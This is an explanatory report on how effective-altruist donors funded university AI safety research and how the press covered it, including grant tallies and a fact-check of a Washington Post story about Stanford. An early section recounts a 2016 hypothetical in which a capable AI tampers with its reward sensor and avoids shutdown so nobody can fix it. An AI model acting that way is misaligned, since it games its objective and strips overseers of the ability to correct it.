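# Press Investigations of Effective-Altruist Funding for Academic AI Research, 2023–2024

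## Who was paying for AI safety research, and why did reporters start to look?

In 2023 and 2024, news organisations and independent writers traced money from a small group of wealthy donors into university research on artificial intelligence (AI). The donors had ties to effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and social movement whose followers try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Their AI funding went mainly to AI safety, research on keeping AI systems from causing serious, and in this setting usually catastrophic, harm. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some writers set out to show where the money went, while others charged that it was setting an academic field's priorities.

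### Safety, alignment and ethics

Effective altruists compare causes before they compare charities. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it listed its three tests for choosing causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025): importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). An unlikely danger that few people study can score well on these tests if the harm would be vast enough.

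The extreme case is existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* describes a scenario in which a machine with superior intelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and behaves in ways incompatible with human well-being. The machine need not be conscious or malicious to do this.

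AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the subject, described the worry in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, as whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. His colleague Holden Karnofsky gave an example in a 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers can train a system to play Atari games by rewarding it for a high score. A much more capable system, acting outside a game, might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid shutdown so that nobody could repair it. Formally, this would be a correct solution to the problem its designers set. The behaviour might also appear only once the system was sophisticated enough to carry it out, in which case earlier tests would show nothing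 wrong.

AI ethics is the usual name for research on harms from AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation of labour. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini did some of its best-known work, on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Their findings persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023).

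Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics disagreed about which harms deserved money and attention first. On the safety side, Karnofsky thought that the AI systems of 2016 did a good deal of good and did not pose the risks that worried him. He expected job losses and inequality from automation to arrive gradually, fall short of global catastrophe and attract other funders, so he ranked them below misuse and accidents involving far more powerful systems. Researchers in AI ethics focus on people whom existing systems already misjudge or watch. Several of them, including Gebru, have argued that talk of future extinction draws attention and money away from those people.

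Karnofsky's ranking depends largely on his forecast that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He acknowledged that it might be more than a century away. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero, or that nobody can estimate it, has little reason to accept the ranking.

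It is harder to say whether safety research took money from ethics research, because the two had largely different funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations helped fund both Gebru's research institute, which raised $3.7 million at its start, and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. A joint AI ethics initiative of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center received $26 million between 2017 and 2022 from donors who included the Knight and Hewlett foundations and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Grant records can't show whether safety research drew attention away from ethics research.

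### The donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. Good Ventures supplied the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff researched causes and directed the giving. By late 2025 they had helped the couple give more than $4 billion to many causes, including malaria vaccines, the treatment of farm animals and AI.

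AI safety became a priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, called this a larger "bet" than it was placing on any other cause that year, though he measured the bet in senior staff time and warned that he might not find many large grants to make. Few people worked on the problem, and most of the organisations that did were connected to effective altruism and had little overlap with mainstream machine-learning research. He thought that the culture and institutions of academic AI gave researchers little incentive to engage with catastrophic risk, and he wanted leading figures in the field to take it up, so he planned to fund academic centres, workshops, individual researchers, fellowships and calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy thus said publicly from the start that it hoped to expand a neglected area of academic research, which is evidence of its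 intent but does not show how far the grants succeeded.

Karnofsky also had doubts. He wrote that encouraging particular lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers could do more harm than good, and he worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" made up of its closest advisers and the effective altruism community. To find sceptics, his staff asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoke to 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Most seemed broadly supportive, but most had also given the subject little thought, and a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of strong scepticism declined to talk. The conversations were a useful check, though people who agree to talk tend to be more sympathetic.

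Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, brought much more money to AI safety, a small field that already existed. Its claim that, from 2015, it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" is generous. The *Timeline of AI safety* traces the field's first dedicated organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to 2005. It names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders.

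Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, kept giving. Since 2019 much of his money has moved through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and has a changing group of independent assessors recommend grants to him and other donors. His giving reached $15–20 million in 2021, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, after the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum rose. Much of that money went to AI safety.

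The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and lasted nine months. Its main funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its staff included William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism, and Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy. The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. About $20 million of that was for AI, less than went to either biological risks or the effective altruism movement itself.

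The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, both receives and gives grants. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the call for research proposals that followed. The institute later announced a $25 million grants programme and credited the money to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency community.

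The label "EA-linked" fits some of these donors better than others. Open Philanthropy funded the effective altruism movement directly, and Bankman-Fried professed its philosophy. The label fits Musk and Buterin less well, and counting every dollar from the Future of Life Institute as effective altruist money gives a larger total than counting only Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future Fund.

### How donor money reaches a university

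The simplest way to fund research is a grant to a centre. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies technology and national security, opened in 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Such a grant pays for salaries and a programme of work, and the centre's leaders choose most of the projects.

A project grant is narrower. A professor proposes a piece of research, and the donor funds it through the university. Future Fund gave Cornell University $1.5 million for AI safety research, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Donors can also invite many proposals at once. In the 2015 call for proposals that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded, a panel of expert reviewers chose the winners. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing.

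The donor of a doctoral fellowship chooses which student to fund. According to the Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows*, a student receives five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The money is for work on "AI existential safety", as the institute defines it, so the general subject is set before the doctorate starts. The institute's postdoctoral scheme also requires a mentor at the host university to promise in writing to support the fellow's research, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*, a listing for would-be applicants.

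Some money reaches universities through another nonprofit, often the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Tallinn has funded. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory was due $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Moskovitz, with the Berkeley initiative listed as the receiving charity for both grants. Cornell and Stanford were to receive their grants in that round directly. A search of the list by receiving charity would therefore miss Chicago's grants.

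Other payments bypass university accounts and go to students, organisers or student groups. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations run by effective altruists, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The grants average about $43,000, and many went to individuals. A university may have no record that one of its students received a grant.

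### From the FTX collapse to the open letters

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had just resigned, either the day before, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), or the same day, according to later reports. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

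University researchers were among the people waiting for those grants, so coverage of the exchange's failure extended to academic funding. For the Reuters article *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) went through archived copies of the fund's deleted website. She found at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, with grants of more than $100,000 each, and calculated that university-linked projects had received more than $13 million. The total is based on announcements, so it may include money that was never paid. Korbinian Kettnaker, whom she interviewed, had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022 on the promise of $158,000 from the fund, but the money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until the end of January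 to find another source, and he left on 1 February.

The $13 million also covered every other kind of research the fund supported, so it is a poor measure of AI funding alone. Howcroft could learn even less about payments made outside university accounts. One student, who asked not to be named, guessed from online groups and forums that hundreds of students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each.

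OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month FTX filed for bankruptcy. Microsoft and Google brought out rival chatbots in February 2023, and AI became front-page news. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in which AI executives and researchers put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Time* ran "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June.

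An idea that had concerned only a few institutes had now reached legislators, and reporters asked who had been paying for it. Both letters were linked to the same small group of donors. Tallinn had co-founded the institute behind the March letter, and Open Philanthropy had provided most of the Center for AI Safety's money, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that July. However, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of the movement, conceded in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", that many who signed in March did not believe in an existential threat and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

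Some of the claims circulating about money were imprecise. In the same essay, Weiss-Blatt wrote that Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds. That is difficult to reconcile with two other figures: the Chronicle of Philanthropy recorded $10 million from Musk in 2015, while the institute credited a $25 million programme to Buterin and the Shiba Inu community.

Three publications did most to shape the argument over universities. The Washington Post published a news feature about Stanford and other campuses in July 2023. That autumn, Politico began a series of news reports on the people whom Open Philanthropy's money had placed around policymakers in Washington, some of them through university centres. Wired published an opinion essay in November 2022 by Gebru, who had taken a side in the dispute over priorities and needed funding for her own institute.

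People outside the newsrooms made the funding maps, which link donors to the organisations they pay and usually give a total. Weiss-Blatt's map was the most widely noticed, and it was advocacy. She wanted readers to see a coordinated campaign, and Techdirt ran her review of 2023 under a tagline about a cult. She claimed that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Her sources were the funders' own websites and two public databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's list of donations.

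## What do the grant records show about money going to universities?

Open Philanthropy kept a public database of its grants, where readers can look for figures reported in the press. The entries are good evidence of who received each grant, how much it was, and roughly what it was for. Totals are harder to calculate because some money reached university laboratories through other organisations and some amounts changed after publication. The total for universities also depends heavily on whether it includes one think tank at Georgetown.

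### What an entry contains

Each entry in Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants has a title, a recipient, a focus area, an amount and a date. Most entries from before mid-2025 also have a short page on the grant's purpose. The organisation stopped producing those summaries after that, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* is a typical grant record. It lists $5,555,550 to the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. The money was to last five years and help launch a centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Because the whole sum is recorded under one month, a chart of giving by year would show this grant as a spike in 2016 and nothing for the next four years, when the centre was still spending the money.

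Nearly every entry describes a grant that Open Philanthropy "recommended", which in practice meant that it was paid. Staff usually began with a phone call, since there was no standard application, and an investigator then worked out a proposal with the prospective grantee over one to three months. Once senior staff approved it, Open Philanthropy sent a formal recommendation to a partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carried out the legal checks and paid. Partners made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, and grantees had asked to cancel most of the rest. In 2023 the median university received its money 52 days after conditional approval, compared with 25 days for other American nonprofits.

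Reuters based its university total on the FTX Future Fund's announcements, which were a much weaker guide to payment because the fund collapsed before paying all the grants it had announced.

The database lists "grants, contracts, and investments we have recommended", according to its heading, which DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* reproduces. The total of its amount column may therefore combine gifts with purchases of research.

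Recorded amounts also change. Open Philanthropy paid for interns at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI through a separate charity, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* first listed the sum as $500,000. A later copy on Longterm Wiki, an outside site that republishes the entries, lists $1,050,000 and notes that the amount changed in May 2025, but gives no reason. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* records that a scholarship recipient returned $700 in 2020 and Open Philanthropy corrected the total. Because new figures replace old ones, two people who add up the same grants a year apart can reach different totals without either making a mistake.

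### What the database leaves out

Open Philanthropy published "almost all" of its grants. It withheld some to protect grantees living under hostile governments and others because the grantee had asked for privacy. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, it also sometimes withheld information about grantees working on contentious political issues, because the information "could help their opponents prepare to counter them". Nobody outside the organisation can say how much AI money went to grants withheld for these reasons. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide for people seeking grants, used public grants for its figures on Coefficient Giving and acknowledged not knowing the nonpublic total.

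Payments to individuals are public but hard to trace. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages. It also grouped similar grants on one page, including those for its university organiser fellowship, which paid people to run student groups. One such entry, for people pursuing "work and study" related to AI risk, lists a single total of $113,372. That total doesn't show how many people it covered or which universities, if any, they attended.

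Adding up grants by their listed focus area can also give the wrong total. In December 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $885,000 for AI safety research and field-building at the University of Texas at Austin, but filed the grant under global catastrophic risks, as Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* shows. Open Philanthropy's own list of AI grants includes it, but an AI total based on the printed focus area would leave it out. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists one $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, under both AI and biosecurity, so adding the totals for the two subjects would count it twice.

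The database's most important gap for universities is that the listed recipient is sometimes an intermediary. The Center for Human-Compatible AI received $17.7 million through Berkeley in three grants. Open Philanthropy also supported the centre through a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, with $705,000 for machine-learning researchers and other help, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and part of a system administrator's time, and $1,050,000 for interns. The grants to the charity total $2.9 million, about 14% of the combined $20.6 million. The true share is higher, because Open Philanthropy had made earlier grants for the same collaboration in 2017 and 2019.

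Professors elsewhere used the same route. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* records $40,000 for a project led by Samuel Bowman of New York University. Payments to universities took about twice as long as payments to charities, which may partly explain why they used it, though the entries don't give a reason.

The records also leave out the discussions that came before a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes internal discussions that occasionally lead to substantial changes in a proposal, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra member of staff. Investigators usually ask for an update every six months or so, but by default the organisation requires no formal written report. An entry therefore shows what a professor and a funder agreed on, but not whether the professor would have done the same work without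 the grant.

### The university grants

The table lists grants to universities, with their dates, through the end of 2024. They include the largest, to Georgetown and Berkeley, and a group of smaller grants from the second half of 2024.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | UC Berkeley | Launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, five years | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy |
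| Jan 2019 | Georgetown | Launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, five years | $55,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2019 | UC Berkeley | Graduate students and postdocs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dec 2019 | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt's students, three years | $1,111,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Jan 2021 | UC Berkeley | Renewal for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, five years | $11,955,246 | Good Ventures |
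| Jan 2021 | Georgetown | General support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $8,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aug 2021 | Georgetown | General support for the same centre, three years | $38,920,000 | Good Ventures |
| Jul 2024 | Cambridge | Data science benchmark | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Aug 2024 | UC Berkeley | Software engineering benchmark | $739,866 | Good Ventures |
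| Sep 2024 | Princeton | AI research and development benchmark | $863,143 | Good Ventures |
| Sep 2024 | Oxford | "LLM Research Replication" | $622,167 | Good Ventures |
| Oct 2024 | Maryland | Cybersecurity benchmark | $1,721,079 | Good Ventures |
| Dec 2024 | Texas at Austin | AI safety research and field-building, two years | $885,000 | Longterm Wiki |

The grant records show three grants to Georgetown totalling $101.9 million. Coverage has often been less precise. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) put the money that Georgetown's centre, CSET, received from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million. That figure probably comes from CSET's own announcement that its main funder was increasing its grant by $42 million, which would bring the original $55 million to $97 million. The records list $46.9 million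 in grants after the first, about $5 million more than CSET announced, but the difference is small relative to the total.

Open Philanthropy explained at unusual length why it funded the Georgetown centre. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff predicted that demands for government action on AI would grow and that policymakers would need good advice. They thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. They also worried that the centre might draw attention to AI too early and prompt harmful regulation, and said they would have to reconsider their support if its founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy still made the $38.9 million grant that August.

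The Berkeley centre, by contrast, trains graduate students and does technical research on AI, and the 2021 renewal was meant to expand both. The payment to Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, was for students working on robustness (whether a system still behaves well in unfamiliar conditions), how machines might learn human values, and how to combine many people's preferences.

Individual professors generally received much less. At Carnegie Mellon, Zico Kolter received $330,000 for work on robustness and Aditi Raghunathan received $343,235 to study adversarial examples (inputs optimised to make a model fail), both over three years. Their colleague Graham Neubig received $547,452 for a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what a system can do. Stanford received $153,820 for alignment research by professor Clark Barrett and student Scott Viteri. According to Open Philanthropy's *Cornell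 University — AI Safety Research*, Cornell's Lionel Levine received $342,645 for work on alignment and safety.

Other grants paid for projects that someone outside the AI safety field might just as easily have proposed. Yale received $596,200 over two years to measure how persuasive large language models are. The University of Minnesota received $74,132 to test how well the models can automate legal work, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $133,402 to build a database. The grants to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Cornell, Yale, Minnesota and Santa Barbara total $2.5 million, about a fortieth of what Georgetown received.

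The cluster of benchmark grants in 2024 followed Open Philanthropy's late 2023 call for proposals to test AI agents on realistic tasks. In a call of this kind, the funder chooses the subject and applicants design the research. Companies and governments can also use the results, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer system.

### The partnership with the National Science Foundation

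In 2023 Open Philanthropy also recommended $5 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that funds much of the country's university science, for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The NSF would regrant the money to research projects.

The arrangement was public. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals posted that February, carried the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Applicants had to address more than accuracy and efficiency. Granted AI, a grant-search site, reproduces a passage about systems that withstand extreme events and are monitored for "anomalous and unsafe behavior".

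On 31 October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov reported went to 11 projects. The average award was just under $1 million, about three times what Open Philanthropy typically gave a professor directly. Two of the awards involved the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes one of them, for which Nikolai Matni and George Pappas proposed to connect how a system is designed before use with how it adapts afterwards. Other winners worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. These are established subjects in engineering and machine learning.

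The total for this programme depends on how the grants are counted. Open Philanthropy's database lists its $5 million contribution as a single grant to a government agency, so a search for grants to universities misses it. The university awards add up to $10.9 million, but that includes public money as well as private donations. If the whole $5 million had gone into the first 11 awards, it would have covered 46% of their value. The share was probably smaller, because the agency had a second deadline in January 2024.

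For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, a funding map that includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk's gift and the final awards would also count some of the money twice. It is unclear whether the institute's doctoral fellowships count as university funding, because the money is tied to a student even when the university receives the tuition.

### Sorting a sample by recipient

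The database has no field for the type of recipient, so anyone who wants to know what share went to universities has to sort the entries by hand. Two runs of neighbouring entries make a workable sample: the ten AI grants from July to October 2024 at the top of Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, and 25 entries from Open Philanthropy's own list, most of them from early 2025. The 35 entries total $39.0 million. The sample is later than most of the press coverage and far too small to represent the whole programme, but its entries weren't chosen because they were universities, as they would be in a list of well-known grants.

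| Type of recipient | Entries | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University technical and safety research | 9 | $6.7 million | 17% |
| University policy and social research | 2 | $9.0 million | 23% |
| Training course at a university | 1 | $0.1 million | under 1% |
| Individuals and prizes | 3 | $0.8 million | 2% |
| Nonprofits and other outside groups | 20 | $22.4 million | 57% |
| Companies | 0 | none | 0% |

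Universities received about 41% of the money. Most of that came from two grants: $5.4 million to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million to MIT for research on AI trends and their effects. For technical research alone, the figure is 17%, a slight undercount because the records list no amount for one grant to the University of Texas at Austin.

Three payments listed in other rows could be counted as university grants. Berkeley's InterACT Lab received $775,000 through the university and $59,400 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that also received $30,000 for MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, received $680,000 under his own name for research on benchmarks. Moving the $59,400, $30,000 and $680,000 payments to the university rows raises the university share from 41% to 43%. The sample has no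 companies, although Coefficient Giving allows grants to for-profit firms when a project has a charitable purpose.

Whether to count Georgetown affects the universities' share much more than any of these choices. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy said its AI programme had made more than 320 grants worth more than $450 million. Georgetown's $101.9 million is nearly 23% of that. Seventeen other university grants in the programme total $25.8 million: the Berkeley, Cambridge, Princeton, Oxford and Maryland grants in the first table, and the eight to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Cornell, Yale, Minnesota and Santa Barbara. University grants make up about 6% of the programme's funding without Georgetown and about 28% with it.

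Both percentages are minimums, because the 17 grants are a selection. They leave out, for example, Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students in AI and everything that passed through the Berkeley charity or the National Science Foundation. The 41% in the later sample gives an idea of how far the balance may have shifted once the calls for proposals began to produce grants. A full count would not change Georgetown's own share of nearly 23%.

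There are reasonable arguments for counting Georgetown and for leaving it out. The centre belongs to the university's School of Foreign Service, and Georgetown received the money, so a total of payments to universities has to include it. But the centre does policy analysis for government, with more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports within its first few years. A computer science department would learn little from the $101.9 million about how much one donor paid for research in its field. Readers need to know whether a university total measures all payments to universities or only funding for research in fields like computer science.

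These sums are modest compared with overall academic AI funding. The National Science Foundation alone put more than $800 million into AI in the 2023 fiscal year, funding about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. Georgetown's grants and the 17 others, spread over more than eight years, total about a sixth of that year's spending. Other private donors also gave on this scale. In 2022 Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $148 million to help postdoctoral fellows apply AI to science and engineering, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Little of that other money went to research on catastrophic risk, so Open Philanthropy's share of that much smaller field was certainly larger, but the grant databases don't include the total needed to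 calculate it.

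## What did the Washington Post report about Stanford and other campuses, and was it accurate?

On 5 July 2023 the Washington Post published "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse" by its reporter Nitasha Tiku. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted it. Tiku argued that wealthy technology donors, above all Open Philanthropy, were recruiting students at prestigious universities to work on the danger of AI escaping human control. Most of her figures were right or nearly right, but several were maximums or broad totals, and she used them in sentences about students, which gave a misleading idea of how much money students were receiving.

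The main reply came the next day on the EA Forum, an online discussion board for effective altruists. A user named Lizka (2023) had summarised Tiku's article there in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, and Aaron Gertler, an Open Philanthropy employee, responded to the article in the comments. He thanked Tiku for letting his employer respond to several points before publication. He disputed how she had presented some figures but didn't say any were false.

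### Who Tiku interviewed and what she read

The Post's story focuses on three people at Stanford. Paul Edwards, a fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist and professor of medicine, taught a first-year course on preventing human extinction. Gabriel Mukobi, 23, had just graduated and had helped organise a student group, Stanford AI Alignment.

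From outside Stanford, Tiku quoted AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton who spoke about the movement's influence on AI culture. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, sent a statement.

She also had the plan Mukobi had published for his group, two emails he had sent to student mailing lists, and Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post on why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. She credited Karnofsky with observing that working on these risks brought little status or money at the time. She then wrote, without giving a source, that Open Philanthropy had set out to build a supply of young people who would join top companies and "agitate for change from the inside". The plans Karnofsky announced in 2016 were largely for academic research.

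Tiku's evidence about the student group and the extinction course is good. But she quoted no member of Stanford's computer science faculty, so she offers little evidence about whether the university's AI researchers had changed their minds or their work.

### The Stanford grants

Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy had awarded Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which they directed together. If anything, that amount is slightly low, since two grants total $1.75 million. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* lists $250,000 for the two men's educational work in December 2019, and Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists $1.5 million over two years in January 2021.

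The initiative opened on 15 May 2020, according to its EA Forum entry, eight months before the larger grant, so only the first grant can have helped launch it. It started small. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described a speaker series and $7,500 summer stipends for undergraduates, with Open Philanthropy paying for 10 to 20 projects. The stipends would have cost $75,000 to $150,000 in total.

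Open Philanthropy also gave money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the same charity that handled payments for Berkeley's AI centre. It gave the charity $210,000 for the Stanford summer fellowships and then another $400,000 in June 2022. It also agreed to reimburse up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, for people attending a Stanford conference. These payments bring Open Philanthropy's support to almost $2.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $125,000 and EA Funds gave $60,000, for a total of about $2.6 million from the three donors. Open Philanthropy later listed another $630,000 for general support, but the entry is undated, so the gift may have come after the article.

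Tiku was less exact about what the money was for. She described the initiative as supporting student research in AI safety. Open Philanthropy said both early grants were for education about global catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change, and it filed the $1.5 million under that heading instead of under AI. The course that led to the initiative covered four threats, including AI. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, a profile of the course from early in the coronavirus pandemic, opens with a student who had come to take the pandemic threat more seriously. The Luby Lab's *Existential Risks*, a page on the initiative's aims, lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and climate change, but not AI. Some of the initiative's students did work on AI safety, but a reader of the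 Post would think the whole $1.5 million had gone to it.

Tiku left out a grant that was much closer to AI research. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years to support Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who works on AI. That is nearly as much as the large grant to the initiative. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had also recommended $2,937,000 to Stanford for a test of how well AI agents carry out cybersecurity tasks and $880,000 for a test of how well they generate research ideas. Anyone studying how donors might influence AI research at Stanford would have to start with grants like these. Tiku was writing about recruitment, which is easily confused with research funding because both involve the same donor and university.

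### The student group and its plan

The best evidence in the article for organised recruitment is *The Tree of Life*, a plan Mukobi published in the summer of 2022 that compared the growth of his group to a tree. Organisers would email student lists and speak briefly in classes to attract many students to an introductory session with free food and books. Those who wanted more would join a reading group, where organisers could also see who understood the material and might suit the work. The most promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one advice and weekly co-working sessions, and the group would then help them find jobs. Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students who took up careers in AI alignment and would not otherwise have done so.

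So "funnel" and "pipeline", which look like a critic's words in the Post, were Mukobi's own. The plan also supports Tiku's observation that an email Mukobi sent to students that September mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Stanford's effective altruism group had split off the alignment group partly to reach students who would be put off by the parent movement. Mukobi's second reason, also reasonable, was that a person can care about AI alignment without sharing the rest of an effective altruist's outlook.

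Tiku quoted Mukobi's intention to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" but left out his qualification that this would last until the group had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until relations improved between researchers who work on alignment and those who work on making AI more capable. The omission makes a temporary caution sound like a settled policy of avoiding academic critics. Tiku also did not mention a note Mukobi had added to the plan on 15 June 2023, almost three weeks before the article appeared, in which he said that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of it. She did report how the year had gone, with the student seminar counting for course credit and 100 students completing the group's discussion programme.

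Those students had chosen to attend. Mukobi, the article's central character, also told Tiku that Stanford lagged behind the University of California, Berkeley, where younger faculty members were doing research on alignment. His comment fits poorly with the headline about Stanford's fixation.

### How many clubs, and what did organisers earn?

Early in the article, Tiku described the Stanford group as one of "dozens" of AI safety clubs that Open Philanthropy had helped support at universities around the country in the past year. Tiku later wrote that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe over a year and a half, and that "many" of their leaders had received money from Open Philanthropy. The second count is lower even though it covers a larger area and a longer period, so they can't both be right.

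Open Philanthropy's programme for organisers may explain the mix-up, because it paid people who ran groups on effective altruism, rationality and existential risk as well as AI safety. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy listed more than 100 places where it had supported such groups, a few of them cities with no university named. "Dozens" would be fair for all the groups and "about 20" for the AI ones, though Tiku doesn't say where either number came from. Of the five campuses she named as examples, the list includes Harvard, Georgia Tech and Columbia but not MIT, and for New York University it gives only the Abu Dhabi campus. But the list isn't complete, and she said only that many of the clubs had funded leaders.

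Open Philanthropy's own staff had supported her claim that it wanted student groups to produce recruits. In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel wrote in *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* that many people doing the work they valued most credited a university group with setting them on that path. The figures they gave were more modest. Survey respondents assigned effective altruism groups 6–7% of all the credit they gave to sources connected with the movement, and student groups accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or roughly 4–5%. Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly.

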